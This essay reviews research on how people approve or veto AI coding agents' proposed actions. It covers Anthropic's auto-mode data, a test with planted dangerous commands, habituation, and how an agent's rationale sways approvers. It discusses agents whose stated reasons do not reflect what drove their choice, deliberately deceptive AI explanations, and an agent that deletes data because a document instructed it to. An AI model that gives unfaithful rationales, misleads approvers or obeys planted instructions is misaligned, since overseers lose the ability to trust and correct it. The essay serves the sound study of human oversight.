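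Caruso and colleagues also found a larger threshold shift in experiments that gave people feedback after each picture on whether they were right. They suggest that a long run of confirmed "absent" answers teaches people how rare the target is. Without feedback, the shift reverses in some tasks where people sort objects into categories, so people start to include borderline cases in the rare category. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect in ordinary work.

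It is unclear which kind of experiment is more like approving an agent's actions. The developer sees immediately that a deletion freed some space and broke nothing obvious, which may feel like confirmation that they were right to approve it. But nobody tells them after each approval whether the proposal was good, and they may not find out about the missing accounts for months.

People may instead miss rare targets because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to find a coloured T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and in 50% for others, and nobody received feedback. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and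 in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

This is only one experiment, and it relied on self-reported mind wandering, whereas a large body of evidence supports a shift in threshold. The lack of feedback may partly reconcile the two, since a smaller threshold shift would leave more for attention to explain. The difference matters in practice because a larger penalty for wrongful approvals gives approvers a reason to lower their threshold, but an approver whose mind is wandering isn't weighing penalties.

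### Habituation to warnings

Repetition can also reduce attention to the request itself. Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence, and researchers have studied it in people who see repeated security warnings. In the previous section, people paid less attention to reliable automation because other tasks drew them away from monitoring it. Habituation can occur even when a person has no other task and the warning appears in the middle of the screen.

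*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) briefly reviews research showing that repeated exposure to security warnings can reduce attention to them, and that the design of browser warnings and security dialogs affects how people respond. In studies of Android permission requests, people paid limited attention to the requests and had a limited understanding of them.

Approval requests from a coding agent have features that encourage habituation. They arrive often, look alike and are nearly always harmless. But unlike a phone's camera permission request, they can contain new commands that the agent chooses as it works. The approver has to judge what each command would do and whether it fits the task. A familiar-looking request may contain a command the approver has never seen, and someone who responds only to its appearance will treat it like all the others.

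Signal detection theory assumes that the approver takes in some evidence from each request. A habituated approver may press the button without reading the request, and changing their approval threshold would then make no difference.

### Approval data from Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, would start in "auto mode" by default on several plans. In this mode, people no longer approve each action. Instead, an automated check reviews actions and blocks those that look dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the evidence for this change, including how often users approved requests and an experiment on whether people notice dangerous ones.

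Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. Anthropic concludes that many users click through permission prompts by reflex but scrutinize plans more closely.

The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because even a perfect approver accepts nearly everything when bad proposals are rare. It also excludes actions that users had chosen not to be asked about. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate, but the two figures may come from different mixes of users and prompts, so the increase doesn't establish that people became less careful.

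The comparison with plans is more informative, because it suggests that Claude Code's users don't approve everything they're shown. But users often reject a plan to ask for a better one. Rejecting a plan takes little effort, since the agent hasn't started work and the user can type a correction, and people probably want to change far more than 3% of plans. Both of these lower *β*, so someone who read plans and commands with equal care would still reject more plans than commands.

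### The test with planted commands

The experiment is much better evidence because it measured a catch rate. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

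The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Requiring both a tester and the automated check to approve each command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0%, for the check alone, to 89.6%. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. Those 6 were about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed. This is well below the testers' overall catch rate, so the commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

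Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Habituation could explain the drop, but so could testers learning during the session that dangerous commands were rare. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, so it is also possible that the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start, or that they had different tasks.

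The researchers would need the testers' false-veto rate to tell whether testers had stopped paying attention or had raised their threshold for a veto. Suppose the rate was 1% early in the session. If testers later stopped reading about seven prompts in ten and judged the rest as before, false vetoes would fall in the same proportion as catches, to about 0.3%. If they kept reading everything but demanded more evidence before vetoing, false vetoes would fall further, to about 0.13%. With many ordinary prompts per tester, the researchers could have distinguished between these two explanations, but Anthropic did not publish the false-veto rate.

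Without that rate, nobody can calculate the testers' sensitivity (*d′*) either. It was 0 if they vetoed 13.6% of ordinary prompts, and about 0.8 if they vetoed 3%, the same share that Claude Code users reject. If they vetoed 0.1%, it was about 2.0, which would mean they were fairly good at recognising danger but very reluctant to refuse.

### How far the test applies to ordinary users

The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, because a dangerous command in a test environment threatens nobody's files. A tester who assumes this has good reason to set a high threshold for vetoing. In the worked example, the catch rate fell from 22% to 1% when a wrongful approval went from being 10 times as bad as a false veto to equally bad. Developers protecting their own work might catch far more than 13.6%.

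Other features of the experiment made the command easier to catch. The testers knew that someone was assessing them, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Many real mistakes are less obvious, such as deleting a folder that nobody has opened for ninety days. The 13.6% figure could therefore be too low or too high for ordinary use.

It's also unclear how similar the testers were to Claude Code's users. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its article but paid developers in the chart caption that Willison (2026) quotes. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that the automated check would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands.

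Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was justifying a change to its own product. The post gives reasons to prefer auto mode but omits details needed for a full comparison, such as how often each side blocked harmless commands in the experiment. The counts may still be correct, and the catch rates of 13.6% and 89% are so far apart that moderate flaws in the design would be unlikely to reverse their order. But such flaws could greatly change the size of the difference.

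Anthropic's earlier post reports both kinds of error for a previous version of the check. That version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. It worked in two stages. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the excessive ones. The second stage reconsidered everything the first had flagged, which nearly eliminated wrongly blocked actions but let more bad ones through. Anthropic wrote that this version was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and its August post still recommends that people review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

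Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. An AI model graded the harm. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they can't show how often either kind of review fails across all sessions.

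None of this evidence isolates the effect of a rationale. Anthropic did not compare testers who saw a reason for the dangerous command with testers who saw only the command, so a rationale could have raised or lowered the 13.6%. The testers and the automated check may also have had different information. The version of the check that Anthropic described earlier received the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because the company didn't want those explanations to lead to a bad decision.

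Another experiment had a similar result to the tester study. According to Salerno and colleagues, Yan had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions, and participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's result came only from how it set up its test.

### How practitioners describe their own approvals

People who use these agents describe their own attention more favourably. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one description of how they handled requests, so the percentages below overlap.

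| Statement about permission requests | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I check the file they name | 31.8% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

If 47.7% of the testers had read carefully and every careful reader had caught the dangerous command, the catch rate would have been at least 47.7%, but it was 13.6%. This doesn't prove that the survey respondents exaggerated, because the testers were different people in a different setting. The testers may have been less careful, or careful readers may often have approved the command anyway. Many of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment similarly missed defects after checking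 the code.

The respondents may also have been unusually interested in permissions. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts, social media and online communities, and people with strong views on permissions are more likely to answer a survey about them. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than 33.6% had become less careful over time.

In the interviews, one practitioner worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing so many similar requests. Another found it exhausting to read and answer each one. Others relaxed because the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do little damage. It is reasonable to relax when a wrongly approved command would do less harm, but growing tired of the prompts doesn't reduce that harm.

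The survey's most useful result may be that most respondents said they adjusted their care to the risk. An approver who skims requests to read a file and studies requests to delete one could have a high approval rate and still catch most serious mistakes. But about 86% of testers approved Anthropic's planted commands, which were clearly dangerous and should have prompted extra care. Approvers can only adjust their care if they notice that a request looks dangerous before they read it closely, and by the fiftieth prompt many may have stopped looking for signs of danger.

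## How a rationale can make a bad proposal more acceptable

Few researchers have compared people who get a reason for a proposed action with people who see only the action. Most of the evidence on rationales comes from related decisions, such as whether to grant a favour, accept a computer's answer or trust a plan. A rationale could lead people to approve more bad proposals in at least three ways, each of which would produce different results in an experiment.

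### Three routes to a wrongful approval

Approvers can take a rationale as a sign of the agent's competence. The developer reads that no program has opened "export-old" for ninety days and infers that an agent able to report this has probably checked properly. If approvers reason like this, an uninformative rationale should raise approvals almost as much as an informative one, for good and bad proposals alike. This would raise their veto threshold without changing their sensitivity.

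A rationale can also frame the decision by directing the approver to some facts and away from others. A sentence about when programs last opened the folder makes the developer think about whether it is still used, while a sentence about backups would have made them think about whether copies exist. To detect framing, researchers could attach each of these reasons, both true, to the same bad deletion and compare how often people catch the problem. If the reason frames the decision, people would check as much as before but in different places, and they would mostly miss problems unrelated to the reason.

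Finally, a rationale can replace the approver's own search. The developer might have opened the folder if the request had shown only a command, but the rationale seems to make that unnecessary. This is automation bias, and it would appear in a log as fewer files opened by people who received a rationale. If everyone had to study the same evidence before answering, the rationale should no longer lower the catch rate.

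These routes can operate together, and a study that records only approvals can't separate them.

### Empty reasons at a copying machine

The idea that any reason will do comes largely from a field experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first, with either 5 or 20 pages to copy. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the person at the machine, and large if the experimenter had more.

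| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| Empty | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| Real | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, as the competence route predicts. But Langer and colleagues thought people were agreeing out of habit because the request came with a reason, without taking in what the reason was. For large favours, the empty reason had no effect, and the researchers concluded that people start to think once agreeing takes some effort.

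The samples were small, so the difference between 60% and 93% amounts to five people. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculated that this 33-point difference has a standard error of 14 points, and pointed out that the researchers had many comparisons to choose from. With both sizes of favour combined, 37.5% agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one, so the real reason did better overall. Gelman also found that popular accounts often leave out the large favours, for which the empty reason did not increase agreement.

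Later attempts to repeat the result did not support it. In Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), experimenters also asked to go first at copying machines. People agreed less often when the person asking could control the reason, such as not wanting to wait, than when they couldn't, such as feeling sick, so people must have listened to the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the 1978 result. Folkes used partly different wording, so these were not exact replications. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one the experiment became famous for.

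This theory doesn't clearly apply to approval requests. Approving takes almost no effort, like a small favour, but the consequences can be far larger than a wait at a copying machine. The only consequence the experiment varied was how long people would have to wait, so it can't show whether serious consequences would make an approver think when approving takes so little effort.

### Empty and weak explanations from computers

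In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave thirty people food recommendations from a computer system with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. But with only about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. It also measured trust, not whether people followed bad recommendations.

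Content mattered more in an experiment by Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), reported in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*. Participants watched a system classify images and saw an explanation for each decision. When the explanations made little sense to them, they significantly underestimated the system's accuracy, even though they had seen its results. This is good evidence that people treat explanations as a sign of competence. It also suggests that a poor explanation can count against a system, so an agent's rationale probably has to sound sensible to make a bad proposal more acceptable.

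People can value an explanation without becoming more likely to accept the recommendation. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a test of a prototype that recommended changes to nurses' rotas. Participants valued the explanations and spent more time looking at that part of the screen, but their acceptance rate and confidence did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that participants had treated the explanations as reassurance and had not evaluated them as evidence. That is plausible, but participants may instead have read the explanations carefully and found that they made no difference to their decisions.

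### Explaining why an aid might err

People may also excuse an aid's past mistakes when they know a reason for them. In three studies, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, showed students slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. Students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids. Those who had learned why the aid might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more.

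Explaining a reliable aid's mistakes helps, because people would otherwise ignore its good advice. But knowing how a mistake can happen isn't enough to judge how often it will. Suppose the coding agent deletes a folder that a colleague needed, then explains that the folder's date was wrong. The developer may forgive the mistake and go back to approving deletions quickly. That would be reasonable if wrong dates are rare and the agent now checks for them. But if half the dates on the server are wrong, the same explanation should make the developer more suspicious.

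In this version of the competence route, the approver judges the agent by how well it explains itself and gives less weight to its track record. This could be a particular risk with AI agents, which can produce a fluent explanation for almost any failure.

### Reasons that help right and wrong advice alike

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measured how explanations affected people's decisions when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two, people judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was mostly positive or mostly negative. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose the examples so that the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions.

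One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. People earned a bonus for each correct answer and a larger bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, which they couldn't do by copying the AI every time.

Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, people averaged 89% with the AI's confidence alone and 88% when it also explained its answer. But people who saw an explanation did better when the AI was right, and when the AI was wrong, they did worse on both the beer reviews and the logic questions. Each beer review had only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always gave the right one. The lower accuracy on those reviews therefore means that people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes.

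If explanations make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, they raise the threshold for a veto without helping approvers tell good proposals from bad ones. When nearly all proposals are good, most approvers would experience this as an improvement, because they would wrongly veto fewer good proposals and rarely find out about the extra bad ones they let through.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation for its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on the reviews were easy for people to spot. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the AI less after catching it making obvious errors. Participants learned about these errors immediately because they got feedback after every answer, while approvers rarely get feedback so quickly.

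Participants' descriptions of how they worked give some evidence for the other two routes. Of the 138 people who mentioned using the explanations, 29 said they used them to read faster and only 17 to check the AI's reasoning. Someone who skims the highlighted words lets the explanation replace part of their search. The explanation can also frame the decision. If the AI highlights a review's cheerful first sentence, a reader may stop there and miss the complaint at the end. This evidence is self-reported, and the researchers did not record which sentences people read.

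*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found the same pattern with language models. Participants judged a model's answers but had no way to verify them. They saw the model's reasoning, a summary of it or an explanation written afterwards. Both the reasoning and the explanations written afterwards made people more willing to accept the answers, whether or not they were correct. Only one format, called a dual explanation, made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The task was deliberately hard, but it resembles an approval request in which the agent supplies all the evidence.

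A rationale does not always make a proposal more acceptable. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studied software agents built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation. The researchers suspect that the explanations were too long or complicated. They also cite a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations. If a long rationale tires or confuses people, they could veto more proposals, which would help only if the extra vetoes fell mainly on bad ones.

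### People who reviewed an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied something closer to an approval decision. In a simulation, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks with an AI agent that ran on the language model GPT-3.5. The agent first wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried it out. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each action before it happened, do both, or do neither. Three of the plans were good and three had flaws. One flawed plan, for example, put two currency transactions into a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it would leave one of them out.

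Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. On the three flawed plans, between 3% and 27% of participants, depending on the plan and the group, had trust that matched the researchers' rating. The table gives approximate figures for the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans, because they all judged the same ones. The last column shows how often the agent completed the task correctly when nobody intervened at any stage.

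| Task | Plan | Did not trust it | Correct with no human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions | Flawed | 16% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 16% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 6% | 44% |
| Weekday alarms | Good | 5% | 95% |
| Return flights | Good | 14% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 19% | 6% |

On average, about 13% of these participants distrusted the flawed plans and about 13% distrusted the good ones. If distrust had counted as a veto, they would have rejected flawed plans about as often as good ones, and their approval would have been a rubber stamp.

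That comparison is a little harsh on participants, because the researchers rated the plans as written but asked participants about the result. The credit card plan was flawed but usually worked, so most people who trusted it were right. The plan for Japan was good, but the agent usually went on to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants look slightly better when the tasks are grouped by result, but more than four in five still trusted the plans for the two tasks that almost always failed. About 17% distrusted those plans, compared with 10% for the other four tasks.

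In the trip to Japan task, among people who couldn't edit the plan, the agent reached a correct result for 23% of those who approved its actions one at a time, compared with 6% when it ran unsupervised. Approval helped, but more than three quarters of the trips still ended wrongly. Some of these failures may have come from people who noticed the mistake but couldn't fix it, so the 23% doesn't measure how often people caught mistakes.

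He and colleagues blame the plausibility of the plans, which had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement. But everyone in the experiment saw a plan, so the results can't show that people would have been more suspicious without one. A plan also differs from a rationale because it lists what the agent will do without explaining why. It may still make an agent seem competent, as a rationale can, since both make the agent look methodical.

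Letting people edit the plan did not make their trust more accurate. Editing fixed the currency task for 10% to 13% of them, but it also lowered the average quality of all three good plans. People told to look for mistakes may change things that were right, much as they may wrongly veto a good plan.

### A reasonable process and a wrong answer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) investigated how people justify accepting an agent's mistakes. Its three studies each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, a research agent that browses the web and displays a record of its steps. In the second and third studies, participants judged whether finished answers were correct. They were not approving proposals, and their errors had no consequences.

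In the first study, participants ran tasks themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts gave a wrong result. In six of those, the agent did not find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

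The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. A flowchart showed the process, a short text cited screenshots as evidence, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants caught 9 of 23 wrong or unsupported answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the cited text and 15 of 23 with the checklist. This suggests that a display focused on process hides errors, but each format was tested on different tasks, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

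Half of the participants defended a wrong answer at least once by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. One thought they would have followed a similar process. These participants took the competence route, inferring from a sensible method that the agent had carried it out correctly. But an agent can use a sensible method and still get one step wrong, such as by copying the wrong price from the right website.

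Others pointed to the evidence they were shown. One person who accepted a wrong answer wrote that they could see the information they would have relied on themselves. But another participant complained that an agent's citations push people to think along the same path as the agent, so they can check that path but not the sources the agent left out. This describes framing well, and a developer who checks only the claim about ninety days is in the same position.

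For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record of the agent's steps and compared this new interface with the original. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful improvement. The published averages also allow a more specific comparison:

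| Outcome | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |

The catch rate was therefore the same, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting two fewer correct answers. With the new interface, people were more confident when they missed an error than when they found one. The study was too small to measure these differences precisely, and the true difference in confidence could be close to zero, but nothing in the results suggests that a clearer account of the agent's work helped people catch more errors.

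The checklist marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. These marks came from the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick. The researchers suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence.

### When the agent's reasons are not what drove its choice

Bansal and colleagues had experts write the arguments for the logic questions. An AI agent normally writes its own rationale, and the reason it gives may have had little to do with its choice. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what produced the output.

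*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes the classic test of faithfulness. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that favours one answer, such as a remark suggesting it or a change in the order of the options. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the cue in its written reasoning, the reasoning has left out something that changed the result. It may instead contain a plausible argument for the new answer.

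A developer could try something similar with the deletion by renaming "export-old" to "accounts-2025", leaving everything else unchanged and running the agent again. If the agent no longer proposes to delete the folder, the name affected its decision, even though the rationale mentioned only the ninety days.

Models often fail such tests. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, disclosed using a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. Young (2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights and found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. The two studies covered different models and their figures may not be comparable, but the range within Young's study suggests that an approver can't assume much about an unfamiliar agent's faithfulness. A model's training predicted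 its faithfulness better than its size did. In another study that the paper cites, training that rewarded only correct answers, and not accurate accounts of how the model reached them, left accuracy unchanged but reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points.

These tests mostly use questions with planted cues, so their percentages don't carry over to approval requests. The general problem probably does, since *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use too. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning what matters in its decision. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out important factors.

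A proposal with an unfaithful rationale can still be good. If nobody needs the folder, deleting it is fine, even if the agent chose it only because it was the largest one on the disk. The deletion could also be a disaster even if the rationale about ninety days is faithful. For the approver, faithfulness matters most when the real cause would have been a warning. If the agent picked the folder because a document it had read contained an instruction to delete it, the developer would want to know that, but wouldn't find out by confirming the ninety days. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by keeping the agent's explanations out of its automated check, but a human approver usually sees the explanation first.

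### Explanations that argue for something false

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that deliberately argued for the wrong conclusion, whereas the agents in the studies above were not trying to mislead anyone. In one experiment, 1,192 people in the United States rated from 1 to 5 how true a news headline or trivia statement seemed, received feedback from an AI and could then change their rating. Some saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw a reason. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

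When people judged news headlines, a wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The explanation made the wrong verdict more persuasive, but most of the effect came from the verdict itself, so an agent that gave no reasons would still mislead people.

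Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This result is less convincing, because they had not planned the analysis in advance, and people who already hold a correct belief have less room to move towards it than away from it. The researchers had also selected the GPT-3-written explanations for quality, which probably made them more persuasive than unfiltered output. And they seem to have swapped the labels in one trivia example, where they label as deceptive the correct explanation that an aircraft's "black box" is orange.

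People who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were no less affected by the false feedback. Those who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. But explanations that didn't logically support the verdict did less to make people believe false headlines. This gives the developer some hope, because "no program has opened it for ninety days" does not imply that nobody needs it. The developer could notice this by asking whether the conclusion follows, even without knowing anything about accounts.

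*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined how people respond to such an assistant as they gain experience with it. Language models were very effective at persuading people to accept answers to scientific reasoning questions, including false ones. When people could find out the right answers afterwards, an assistant with a poor record became less persuasive, although their adjustment was far from perfect. Even participants who realised that the assistant was unreliable couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or someone had instructed it to mislead them. A developer would need to resolve the same doubt, because an agent that makes honest mistakes may only need closer checking, while one that is following somebody else's instructions should not have access to the server.

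## When a rationale helps people reject a bad proposal

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment for the US Army on how an agent's reasons affect complacency. People who saw only the agent's proposals accepted 54% of the bad ones, while people who also saw a reason for each proposal accepted 19%. If reasons turned approval into a rubber stamp, one would expect the second group to accept more bad proposals.

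### The convoy experiment

Sixty people, recruited through the University of Central Florida and 21 years old on average, supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles with help from a software agent called RoboLeader. They trained for about an hour and a half, had to score 90% on a test, and then ran three missions of about 30 minutes each. In each mission, the agent proposed six detours to avoid possible dangers. Four of the proposals were good and two were bad. The convoy left its route only if the operator agreed, an arrangement called management by consent.

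Icons on the map marked possible dangers, and a commander sent messages confirming that a danger was real or reporting that it had passed. A detour around a danger that had passed was a bad proposal, and the commander's messages gave operators the information they needed to reject it. Operators also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer the commander's questions.

The researchers assigned 20 people to each of three versions of the agent's messages. The first version only recommended a change of route. The second also included the reason, such as a potential roadside bomb. The third included both of these and the number of hours since the agent had received the information. The rates and sensitivities (*d′*) in the table are approximate because they come from group averages.

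| Message | Catch rate | False-veto rate | Sensitivity *d′* | Decision time | Trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | 46% | 7% | 1.4 | 7.6 s | 58.6 |
| Proposal and reason | 81% | 9% | 2.2 | 7.5 s | 54.4 |
| Proposal, reason and age of report | 56% | 6% | 1.7 | 8.1 s | 61.6 |

Adding a reason raised the catch rate from 46% to 81% (*p* = .001) without significantly changing the false-veto rate. Operators who saw a reason were therefore better at telling bad proposals from good ones. Their overall readiness to veto hardly changed, with the threshold moving from about 1.5 to 1.3. Wright and colleagues give two slightly different sets of false-veto figures, and the table uses the set that better fits the operators' total scores. The group that saw only the reason has the highest sensitivity with either set.

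The improvement doesn't seem to have made anything else worse. Neither decision times nor workload differed significantly between the groups. The researchers measured workload with a questionnaire and, for 36 of the operators, an eye tracker. Operators who saw the reason spotted about as many threats on the cameras as those who saw only the proposal, and raised fewer false alarms, an average of 16 compared with 21.

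Reasons helped some people more than others. In the group that saw the reason without its age, people who were good at rotating objects in their minds judged more proposals correctly than people who were not. In the other two groups, this ability made little difference.

### Why an extra detail undid much of the gain

When the message also gave the report's age, the catch rate was only 56%, significantly lower than with the reason alone (*p* = .016). The difference from the 46% rate without a reason was too small to detect with groups of 20.

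Wright and colleagues suggest that the extra detail made the message ambiguous, which encouraged operators to defer to the agent. They had told operators what the number of hours meant but not how to use it. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) analyzed eye movements and responses and concluded that operators who received the most detailed messages were probably overwhelmed, while those who received no reasons were probably complacent.

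Overall workload was no higher with the most detailed messages, and operators who saw them reported less frustration and time pressure than those who saw only the reason. These results don't support the idea that the detail overwhelmed operators. Another possibility is that "1 hour" made a report look fresh, so operators didn't compare it with a newer message from the commander. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also added only one kind of detail, so it doesn't show that longer reasons generally do harm.

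The operators who caught the most bad proposals gave the agent the lowest trust ratings, significantly lower than those from the operators with the most detailed messages. They also found it less usable than the other two groups did. Some scepticism was justified, since the agent was wrong a third of the time, and the false-veto rate suggests that these operators were not too sceptical.

### A second experiment with a fuller map

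Wright and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 60 new people and a map that also showed possible dangers on the proposed detour. The reasons were also longer, because they listed every danger and the weight the agent gave it. A message might give a potential bomb high weight, a potential sniper medium weight and dense fog low weight.

| Message | Catch rate | False-veto rate | Sensitivity *d′* | Decision time | Trust (12 to 84) |
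|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | 83% | 31% | 1.5 | 10.9 s | 51.0 |
| Proposal and reasons | 85% | 32% | 1.5 | 12.5 s | 51.8 |
| Proposal, reasons and age of reports | 75% | 26% | 1.3 | 12.5 s | 52.0 |

This time, reasons made no significant difference to the catch rate, the false-veto rate, trust or overall workload. But operators who received the most detailed messages spotted fewer threats on the cameras.

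The fuller map seems to have made operators more cautious without making them better judges. Operators who saw only the proposal, without any reasons, caught 83% of bad ones, compared with 46% in the first experiment. Wright and colleagues call this strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings can reduce complacency. But the false-veto rate also rose, from 7% to 31%, and sensitivity hardly changed. Operators could now see dangers on the detour as well, and they refused more good and bad proposals. Their veto threshold fell from about 1.5 to 0.5, and they judged 13.2 of the 18 proposals correctly, compared with 14.1 in the first experiment. This comparison is weaker than those within each experiment because the two experiments had different participants.

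The longer reasons may have failed to help because they gave operators little new to check. They mostly repeated what the icons showed and added only the agent's opinion of how much each danger mattered.

With the fuller map, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about their tendency towards complacency judged fewer proposals correctly. Scores on the same questionnaire had not predicted performance in the first experiment.

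### Other experiments on transparent agents

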